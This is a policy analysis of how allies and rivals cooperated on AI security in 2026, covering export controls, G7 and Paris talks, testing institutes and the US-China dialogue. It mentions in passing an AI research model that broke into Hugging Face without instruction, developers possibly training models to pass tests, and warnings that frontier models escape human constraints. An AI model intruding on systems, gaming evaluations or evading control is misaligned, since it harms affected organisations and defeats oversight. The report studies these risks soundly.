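The American export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to get the same licence to serve a British or Japanese citizen as a Chinese one, until Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls. Yet the United States shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain. Officials who treat AI as a security matter have good reason to work with allies, who face many of the same attackers, but also have reason to hold things back, because anything they share can leak.

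### Why a common enemy makes sharing easier

Suppose British officials discover a trick that removes a popular AI model's limits on hacking. They want to warn Canada so that Canadian banks can prepare, but the warning would also reveal how the trick works. Sharing it makes sense only if the Canadians will act on it and keep it from people who would misuse it. A common enemy makes both more likely. Canadian officials who expect attacks from the same Russian group will take the warning seriously and gain nothing by passing it to Moscow. They probably also have discoveries to offer in return.

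Security can seem the most workable basis for international agreements on AI. After the Paris summit of February 2025, RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argued that focusing on security risks might be more practical than the summit's broad agenda, which had exposed deep divisions.

The same reasoning favours small groups. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a shared secret in a given year.

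| Members | A real group of that size | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Five Eyes | 10% |
| 10 | The network of AI testing institutes | 18% |
| 28 | Signatories of the Seoul ministers' statement | 43% |
| 87 | Countries that supported the New Delhi declaration | 83% |

Governments don't exchange secrets through summit declarations, and some keep them much better than others. Adding a sixth member to a group of five would raise the risk of a leak by nearly two percentage points, so the five will consider what it might offer, such as intelligence, skilled testers, or networks whose failure would hurt them too. A friendly country with none of these may be left out, even if its hospitals need the group's warnings most.

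Whether officials treat allies as partners depends on which kind of security they have in mind. Protecting bank customers in New York is a reason to help a bank in Frankfurt, because an intruder there may be able to reach New York through shared payment systems. But officials who want to keep a national lead in technology will see a French AI company as a competitor, though a less worrying one than a Chinese company.

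### What the G7 leaders agreed at Evian

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) whose leaders meet every year with the European Union. It has no formal powers. Its 2026 summit opened in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, none of them specifically about AI. The only substantial passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors and technology companies. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", but only "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cyber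 security agencies.

The paragraph does not commit anyone to sharing a model, and the leaders did not mention trusted partners or the American controls. Elsewhere in the statement they promised to reduce "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies and to address "the risk of technology leakage". That passage does not discuss dependence on an ally. It follows a complaint about "non-market policies", a phrase the G7 generally uses with China in mind. A year earlier, in a separate statement on AI that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the G7 leaders had said they wanted AI to promote "our national security".

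#### The trusted partners scheme

The leaders and their officials discussed much more than they wrote down. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources on a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of partners from the American ban. Delegates raised it mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies, and another expected no statement on the subject. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the partners would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

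Whether the partner is a country or a company affects who decides which institutions get the model. If Washington approved France as a whole, the French government could presumably decide which hospitals and banks needed it most. If Washington approved companies one by one, an American official would decide, and a large French bank with offices in New York would probably do better than a regional hospital.

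Other accounts of the talks conflict. On 16 June the conservative American outlet Human Events relayed a report that the Trump administration would refuse its G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced models (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*, 2026). A month later, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) described a reported initiative for a US-led coalition built on a trusted partner programme. Bitter also writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to share data and adopt common standards for assessing AI models, but the words he quotes do not appear anywhere in the growth statement.

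The first two reports are compatible if the allies asked for an exemption and Washington was not ready to grant one. Later events fit that reading. The partners Lutnick approved on 26 June were American institutions, and the allies had no immediate need for an exemption once he ended the controls four days later. He credited Anthropic's cooperation and did not mention the allies' requests, so there is no public evidence that the talks at Evian made a difference.

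#### A coalition led by Washington or a platform of democracies?

On the last day of the summit, the leaders had a closed lunch with the heads of about a dozen technology companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, cites a CNBC report based on two anonymous sources for this. According to the headline, Canada agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing models, but nobody made a binding commitment.

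American leadership would have practical advantages because most leading developers are American and subject to US law. It would also suit the companies, which would prefer one set of rules to different rules in each market. Amodei had a more pressing interest, because his company had switched off its two newest models five days earlier to comply with an American order.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and the summit's host, described a more equal arrangement. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said that governments had to keep frontier models from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes", but that the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He wanted a platform where democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about cyber security threats. Ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

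Macron said there was "broad consensus" on the need for cooperation, and he and the company heads agreed on whom to exclude. They did not agree on who should be in charge, which is harder to settle than whether to cooperate. Under an American-led coalition, Washington could keep the final say on access. If the members of Macron's platform really set standards jointly, France could object if Washington cut it off, but it would still have no way to turn a model back on.

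### The Paris declaration of November 2026

The closest follow-up came on 9 November, when Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some by video. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described the meeting beforehand as separate from other work already under way, so it should not be mistaken for the platform he had promised at Evian. The resulting text cites the Evian discussion as groundwork but does not mention the trusted partners scheme or the September meeting of ministers.

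Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Germany and Italy are not on the Dutch government's list either, so only four G7 members signed.

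The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models that covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyber-attacks and weapons. They promised to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing tools. Governments and companies would warn each other of serious incidents, and developers would be able to shut down models within their control. But as Stanciuc reports, the text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA, which campaigns on AI safety, said it was too weak.

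Macron had spoken of authoritarian regimes at Evian, but the Paris declaration names no enemy, and one of its signatories, Bahrain, is a monarchy with little political freedom. Because they named no enemy, the signatories could admit a wider range of countries and include dangers that no hostile person causes, but they also promised each other less. A government that publishes only its non-sensitive findings still has to choose a smaller group with which to share the sensitive ones, and the declaration does not create such a group.

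### Why did the network of institutes choose neither "safety" nor "security"?

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

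The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change of name to its "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but does not explain why the members chose a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, talked about trust, and the announcement uses "safety" only in the network's old name and "security" only in the name of Britain's institute.

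The network probably chose "measurement" for its new name because its members' own names had diverged. By then the United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name and Britain had replaced it with "security", while the Canadian and Singaporean institutes still called themselves safety institutes. The network's old name would have described two important members badly. "Security" would have fitted Britain, but it might have made the network look like an extension of an American alliance, which could be awkward for Kenya or Singapore. All ten members could accept "measurement" because they all test models, whatever they hope to prevent.

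Translation may also have made a neutral name attractive, because the French word *sécurité* can mean both "safety" and "security". France's institute translates it as "security" in its English name, while CeSIA translates it as "safety". On the French presidency's English page, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the November declaration has both words in its title, but its French title has only *sécurité*.

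#### What the members do together

The network runs joint tests mainly to find out whether different institutes get the same results. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method changed the scores. Later exercises compared models in ten languages and looked at AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyber-attacks.

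Two governments could disagree about whether the same AI model is dangerous because their institutes test it differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 30% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten will record at least one success about 97% of the time.

The members completed their first joint guidance on evaluating AI models in 2026 and met in Seoul around the same time. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance tells outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, record their settings and scoring, and get a model to perform at its best. It doesn't depend on having a shared enemy and could be useful to a tester in any country, including China.

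The members become more secretive when they test for weapons or cyber-attack risks. In a paper that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but also for "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain their purpose and method but withhold sensitive test questions and details of jailbreaks, because criminals could use this material and developers could train their models to pass the tests. Another institute then couldn't fully check the result unless it received the withheld material privately. The British and American institutes assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3 together, without the other eight members.

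A neutral name also leaves the hardest decisions to governments. The members can agree that a model completed 28 steps of a simulated attack and still disagree on whether its maker should release it. CAISI, the American member, is tasked with opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome, so it can help the other members measure a danger and then object to the rules they adopt in response.

### Intelligence partners and their joint guidance

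The Five Eyes countries have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s and have long-established rules for handling each other's classified material, so they do not need a new agreement for every exchange of secrets. Their cyber security agencies also publish joint advice. One agency usually drafts the text and its partners comment and add their names, so a company that operates in London, Sydney and Toronto gets the same advice in each city.

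In April 2024 agencies from all the Five Eyes countries issued guidance on deploying AI systems securely. More countries can join when the subject is less sensitive. Agencies from 18 countries, including Nigeria and Chile, endorsed the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, and in December 2025 German and Dutch agencies joined most of the Five Eyes in issuing advice on using AI in the control systems of factories and power plants.

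Anyone, including attackers, can read the agencies' published advice, but membership of the Five Eyes also gives an agency access to the evidence behind it. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 forecast a rapid change in hacking but did not include the basis for the forecast. The Canadian agency could presumably ask its partners for it, but a ministry in Portugal had to rely on the agencies' reputation when deciding how much to spend.

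Even these close partners do not sign everything together. Three American agencies signed the September advisory on distillation without any foreign partners. That may be only because the companies complaining were American. But the advisory also described the harm as a threat to American technological leadership, and Australia and Britain have less reason to defend that than to protect their own hospitals from intruders.

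### When Washington controls the access

By June 2026 many European organisations depended on American AI, but some could not get the best models for finding software flaws. Rose and colleagues report that no European bank had received Mythos and that the European Union was seeking access to study its implications. Anthropic had chosen the model's first users before the Commerce Department imposed any controls. European defenders therefore needed permission from an American company and then, for 18 days, from the American government as well.

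Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, argues that the allies had moved from debating regulation and safety pledges to a harder dispute over who may use the most powerful systems, on what conditions, and whether governments can switch them off. Lutnick's letter, for example, treated British citizens like any other foreigners, even though AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. Liz Kendall hoped that such expertise would make Britain an "indispensable partner".

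Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that Europe needed to catch up on technology, according to Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, instead stressed mutual dependence, saying that the United States and the European Union used "each other's trusted technology" and that their financial systems were connected. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that she argued both sides would benefit if citizens and companies could use the best models safely.

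Von der Leyen could have pointed to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. American AI depends on these machines, just as European banks depend on American software. But an American official can interrupt a European company's access to a model in one evening, whereas stopping deliveries of new machines would take months or years to slow American AI, because existing factories would keep running.

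Merz's remedy is also slow. The Commission had already announced "gigafactories", large computing centres meant to give the region its own computing power, and proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. Critics told iTnews that Europe was years behind. On 2 December the French presidency announced a public-private venture for "sovereign AI research" (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). A day later Macron again called for faster investment to keep up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026).

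Spending on computers would make a European laboratory with its own model harder to cut off overnight, because the processors it already had would keep working. But the spending could also increase Europe's dependence on American processors. Most of the specialised processors for training AI are American designs, and the US government already controls their export to some countries, so the laboratory would still need US consent to buy the next generation.

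### What can middle powers do together?

A middle power is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China alone, such as Canada, France, Japan or South Korea. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, meaning that a country should be able to influence, develop and use AI in line with its national interests. This is less demanding than building everything at home, since a country might influence AI through its laws, purchases or place in the supply chain.

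The other piece, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger working together than apart. It appeared on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, when the immediate worry was Mythos rather than American export controls. The controls strengthened the argument because countries that had feared the same attackers now also had a problem with the same supplier.

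Cooperation can help allies both test AI models and secure access to them. Countries that test models together can avoid repeating each other's work and warn each other of what they find. They can also negotiate for access as one large customer. A company that would hardly notice losing Norway's business might change its terms for all of Europe, Canada and Japan. But a joint negotiation with Anthropic does little against an order from the US government, which Anthropic has to obey. The allies would need an agreement with Washington to protect themselves against such an order.

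The most ambitious plan is to build a frontier model jointly. In November 2025 two officials of the Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual conference on global problems, signed a call for "mid-sized economies" to do so. The proposal behind it, co-written by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that countries without their own advanced models or the hardware to train them would have to choose between "dependence and weakness" (Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025)).

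The partners would have to decide where the model runs. If it ran only in France, a Canadian hospital would depend on the French government instead of the American one. Running copies in every member country would solve that, but each copy would give spies another place to steal the model from. Bitter also notes that the G7 governments want both sovereignty and cooperation, which are in tension. At Evian, they invited the chief executive of a leading AI company from every member country, not only from the United States. He says the governments are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into technological independence, though some of the programmes he lists, such as France's PROQCIMA, are for quantum computing.

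Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard. A large European bank could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos 5 on some hacking tests, on its own machines without anyone's permission. Controls like those of June could therefore encourage America's allies to rely on Chinese models. These would be weaker than the best American models, and the allies would have to check them for tampering and could not be sure that the next version would also be free.

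### Does restricted access protect allies too?

The United States has a serious reply to its allies' complaints. A powerful hacking model that leaks through one partner can harm all of them, so tight control by the country that hosts the developers protects its allies too. American officials reportedly worried about such a leak through the South Korean company that had received Mythos. Von der Leyen herself praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

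Allies can benefit from a model they cannot use. When Mozilla fixed the flaws that Mythos had found in Firefox, people in Paris received the same update as people in Chicago. For software used worldwide, it may not matter much which country's engineers look for the flaws. A small group of careful American companies could do the work while the model was kept away from intruders for as long as possible.

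This protection does not cover everything that allies need to defend. A German hospital may run software that hardly anyone in the United States uses, and a national tax office has usually adapted its systems to its own country's laws. People working in an American programme have little reason to search these systems for flaws, but attackers do, and they can get an equally good model as soon as open-weight developers catch up. The longer allied defenders wait for access, the less time they have to find and fix the flaws before that happens.

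The reply therefore supports controlling who gets a model, but not treating every foreigner alike. Washington already makes finer distinctions for other sensitive goods. In 2024 the Commerce Department removed most licence requirements for exports of dual-use goods to Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, while keeping strict limits on China and Russia. A rule for frontier models could similarly give access to named hospitals, banks and cyber agencies in allied countries if they met the same security conditions as American partners. A Korean company that failed those conditions would be refused because of its own security weaknesses, and a British hospital would not have to go through the same approval process as a Chinese ministry.

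## Can security bring rival powers and developing countries into agreement?

Allies can warn each other about attackers because they mostly expect attacks from the same people, whereas the United States and China expect attacks from each other. But both countries also have banks that thieves want to rob and power grids that terrorists might want to shut down, and neither government wants a gang to have an AI model that makes such attacks easy. Some diplomats and researchers therefore hope the two rivals can cooperate against non-state actors, meaning people and groups who don't work for any government.

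### The case for a common enemy

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) the day before the two presidents met in Beijing in May. The paper argued that people can misuse a powerful model to do catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was made in San Francisco or Shenzhen. It also predicted that Chinese models would soon match Mythos, a forecast that the free Kimi K3.1 Pro had partly fulfilled by December. Hospitals in Ohio and Shanghai now each have a stake in how carefully companies in the other country release their models.

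A shared interest may not be enough, because much of what helps against criminals also helps a rival's military. Suppose American officials learn that an AI model can remotely shut down a common type of water pump. If they tell Beijing, China can protect its waterworks from extortionists, but its military also learns how to stop the pumps in any American city that hasn't installed the fix. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, there has been strong evidence since 2023 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into American energy, water and communications networks and kept their access for possible later use. Given that history, the officials would probably share the warning with an ally such as Canada but not with China.

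The two governments would also have to agree on who counts as a non-state actor. A contractor might steal secrets for a Chinese ministry and also steal credit card numbers for himself. The United States would want China to arrest him, but China would have good reason not to discuss someone who spies for it.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's (2026) Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion shifted towards politics and trade. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to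 AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months.

The U.S. and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risk in 2025, although Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that joint research on governing AI increased while cooperation on policy broke down. Brookings and Tsinghua University, for example, produced a glossary of AI terms in both languages, which is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

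Mythos brought the officials back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says that Beijing at first suspected the Americans of exaggerating or of seeking a pretext to shut China out. Chinese officials then began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. Anthropic had included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore had a reason to want talks even if it was not worried about terrorists.

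Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the common threat from non-state actors as the main reason for the talks. During the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, he said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such actors from obtaining the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also told CNBC that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, the Americans would start from "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world".

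China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no agenda and did not mention Bessent's protocol, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump's account did little to support the idea that the two countries share an enemy. When reporters asked whether he had raised cyber-attacks with Xi, he answered that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. "You know, what they do, we do too," he said. CSIS called this a notable concession, since American intelligence agencies rank China as the most active cyber threat to the United States.

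### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks. It began in September, and only as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit, two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. The visit produced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, the most concrete results so far.

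The U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical sentences about both, but used different names for the technology. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed on the new name. China's State Council kept using "AI" throughout, as the two texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

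On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of decisions, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies.

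American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differed. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports only that Xi called for better coordination against AI's risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent's wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. A drone that picks out and attacks a single lorry on its own would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not one about major operations.

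| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Described by one side, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | How either side would check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI | Bessent's protocol on non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A general wish to keep AI under human control | Bessent's account of a military agreement |

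BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned one. Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue in or by November, but their accounts of Shenzhen don't mention it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

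### Why criminals dropped off the agenda

Non-state actors were Bessent's main subject in May. By September neither government mentioned them when discussing AI, and in November the presidents' officials talked about human control. One likely reason is that keeping powerful models from criminals would burden China much more than the United States. Criminals can get such models most easily by downloading them, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on open models as a disguised way to hold back its AI industry. They want the talks to leave out restrictions on open models but would welcome joint work on making those models more secure.

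Neither country would have to give up a product to set up an incident channel, and the channel would address a danger that exists even without a common enemy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted by AI Safety in China, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced mainly to one of its own research models, shows how that might happen. If the model had got into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an American intrusion into their grid and had little reason to believe it was an accident.

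The channel would help in such a case only if the Americans admitted the mistake quickly and the Chinese believed them. Technical staff on both ends could exchange records of what the model had done, which would be more persuasive than a diplomat's assurance. But the governments haven't said publicly who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If each government decides for itself what counts as serious, it will be tempted not to report anything embarrassing.

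Ordinary policing offers some support for the hopeful argument. In Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation with the United States against telephone and online fraud had brought "positive results" and could go further. He offered no figures, and this work mostly concerns scams, not frontier models. Still, both governments want to stop fraud and neither needs it for its foreign policy, whereas both engage in hacking.

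#### How much to ask for

Specialists disagree about what the talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society suggests that the governments define "red lines" in areas such as biosecurity, model theft and cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans are too ambitious. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls parallel action, in which each country explains how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither makes its own precautions depend on the other's. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example to follow, because each side already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of them.

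Parallel action avoids the problem of verification, since nobody has promised anything that needs checking. But it can only produce precautions that a country would take alone. The United States has a reason to test a new model for a month if that protects American banks, whatever China does. If holding the model back for a year would protect everybody but give up the American lead, the United States will want China to wait too, and exchanging best practices won't get China to agree to that. Parallel action is therefore achievable and worth having, but it doesn't address the cases in which competition makes AI more dangerous.

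American politicians are divided over even a modest dialogue with China, and not along party lines, according to Semafor. Some see value in a channel but distrust China, while others think talks could backfire. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent both praised the presidents' agreement on human control and said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

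### How China describes the danger

Chinese officials and scholars write about many of the dangers that worried the signatories at Bletchley. In a white paper on arms control in November 2025, the State Council's information office warned that AI could help people make chemical weapons, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also describes a plan by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference for cross-border testing, early warning and emergency response, with the United Nations at the centre.

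China's government is also writing domestic rules. In early November 2026 its economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from design to disposal. A senior legal scholar has called for a law that would let the central government halt any AI system that threatens human existence. Trump's June order explicitly avoids giving the US government a comparable power over new models.

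*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In July, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* had described that fear as more typical of Western debates. The essay has no legal force, but party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which opinions are approved. Because the essay describes a threat to humanity, it gives China a reason to work with its rival, as the theory of macrosecuritisation would predict.

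Chinese security policy also has a political side that democracies cannot share. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that undermines the state. A Chinese official could count a dissident who uses a chatbot to write pamphlets as a malicious user. If China and democratic governments ever try to write a common list of AI misuse, they will agree more easily on fraud than on "harmful information."

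#### A world organisation for AI

China's main diplomatic proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi said the organization would promote cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. Development comes before rules in that list, which suits countries with little AI of their own. It also suits China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the international network of testing institutes and would like its companies' products to become the standard.

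When a journalist asked in September whether China's dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for the world, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the summit in Shenzhen, however, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

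Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing, fraud, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but says that China would not accept a passive role in a framework that the United States had defined alone. Bessent's plan to start from American values and spread them across the world is close to the arrangement she rules out.

### Yvette Cooper and the nuclear comparison

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, wanted countries to go well beyond exchanging best practices and reach international agreement on AI safety and guardrails. She made the case in *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026), published in Chatham House's magazine on 6 July. In passages her office released beforehand, she called AI potentially the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". She wrote that countries had agreed on nuclear weapons only after they saw what happened at Hiroshima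 and asked what would follow if such a weapon "fell into the wrong hands". This time they should not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", she wrote, according to Bloomberg's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns*. She thought Britain was well placed to lead because it had hosted the Bletchley summit.

She is right about the order of events, but Hiroshima did not lead quickly to agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries already had the bomb and the Cuban missile crisis had brought two of them close to war. A disaster with AI might therefore lead to years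 of blame and rivalry before a treaty. That strengthens Cooper's argument for acting early, though it also suggests that fear alone will not bring governments to agreement.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on keeping the technology from hostile states and criminals. Nuclear inspectors can do their work because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and a theft of that amount leaves a measurable shortage. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without stealing it.

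AI chips are a closer match for uranium, since few factories can make the best ones and running them in large numbers takes a great deal of electricity. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but it would be much harder to tell whether they were training a model to find cures or software flaws, and often the same model does both. Governments also owned nearly everything that mattered in the early nuclear age, whereas private companies own today's frontier models and sell access to millions of customers.

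#### The lesson of Chernobyl

A better precedent for the present talks is the convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted in September 1986, during the Cold War. It obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. Five months earlier, on 26 April, a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet authorities had said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the convention on the first day. They could agree so quickly partly because neither had to give up a weapon.

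The AI incident channel resembles this convention more than it resembles an arms treaty or the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared it. But the 1986 convention specifies which facilities it covers, what a country must report and to whom, while the American and Chinese governments have published only one sentence about their channel. An agreed definition of an incident could start with events that are easy to recognise, such as an AI system breaking into another country's computers without being instructed to, or the theft of a model above a certain level of hacking ability. Thefts would be harder to report, because doing so would tell a rival that somebody had broken through a laboratory's defences.

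### What the United Nations can add

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all member states, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members, which the Assembly approved in February 2026.

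Neither the panel nor the dialogue can do much to address AI as a weapon. The Assembly limited both to non-military matters and told the panel not to prescribe policy. The dialogue's agenda includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which can cover malicious use, but it gives equal standing to human rights, open models and the gap between rich and poor countries. Governments can use the dialogue to describe criminal misuse and compare their responses, but not to decide what armies or intelligence agencies may do.

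The panel can be more direct about the danger. Bloomberg cites a recent report for the UN that warned of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI in cybercrime, fraud and disinformation, and found that the technology was developing faster than governments could adapt. Bloomberg doesn't say who wrote it, but the panel was due to present its first findings in Geneva that month. Criminals commit much of the fraud, and states pay for much of the disinformation, so the three dangers call for different kinds of agreement. Russia, which ran one of the propaganda campaigns that OpenAI shut down in October, can support a UN text against fraud without changing anything it does.

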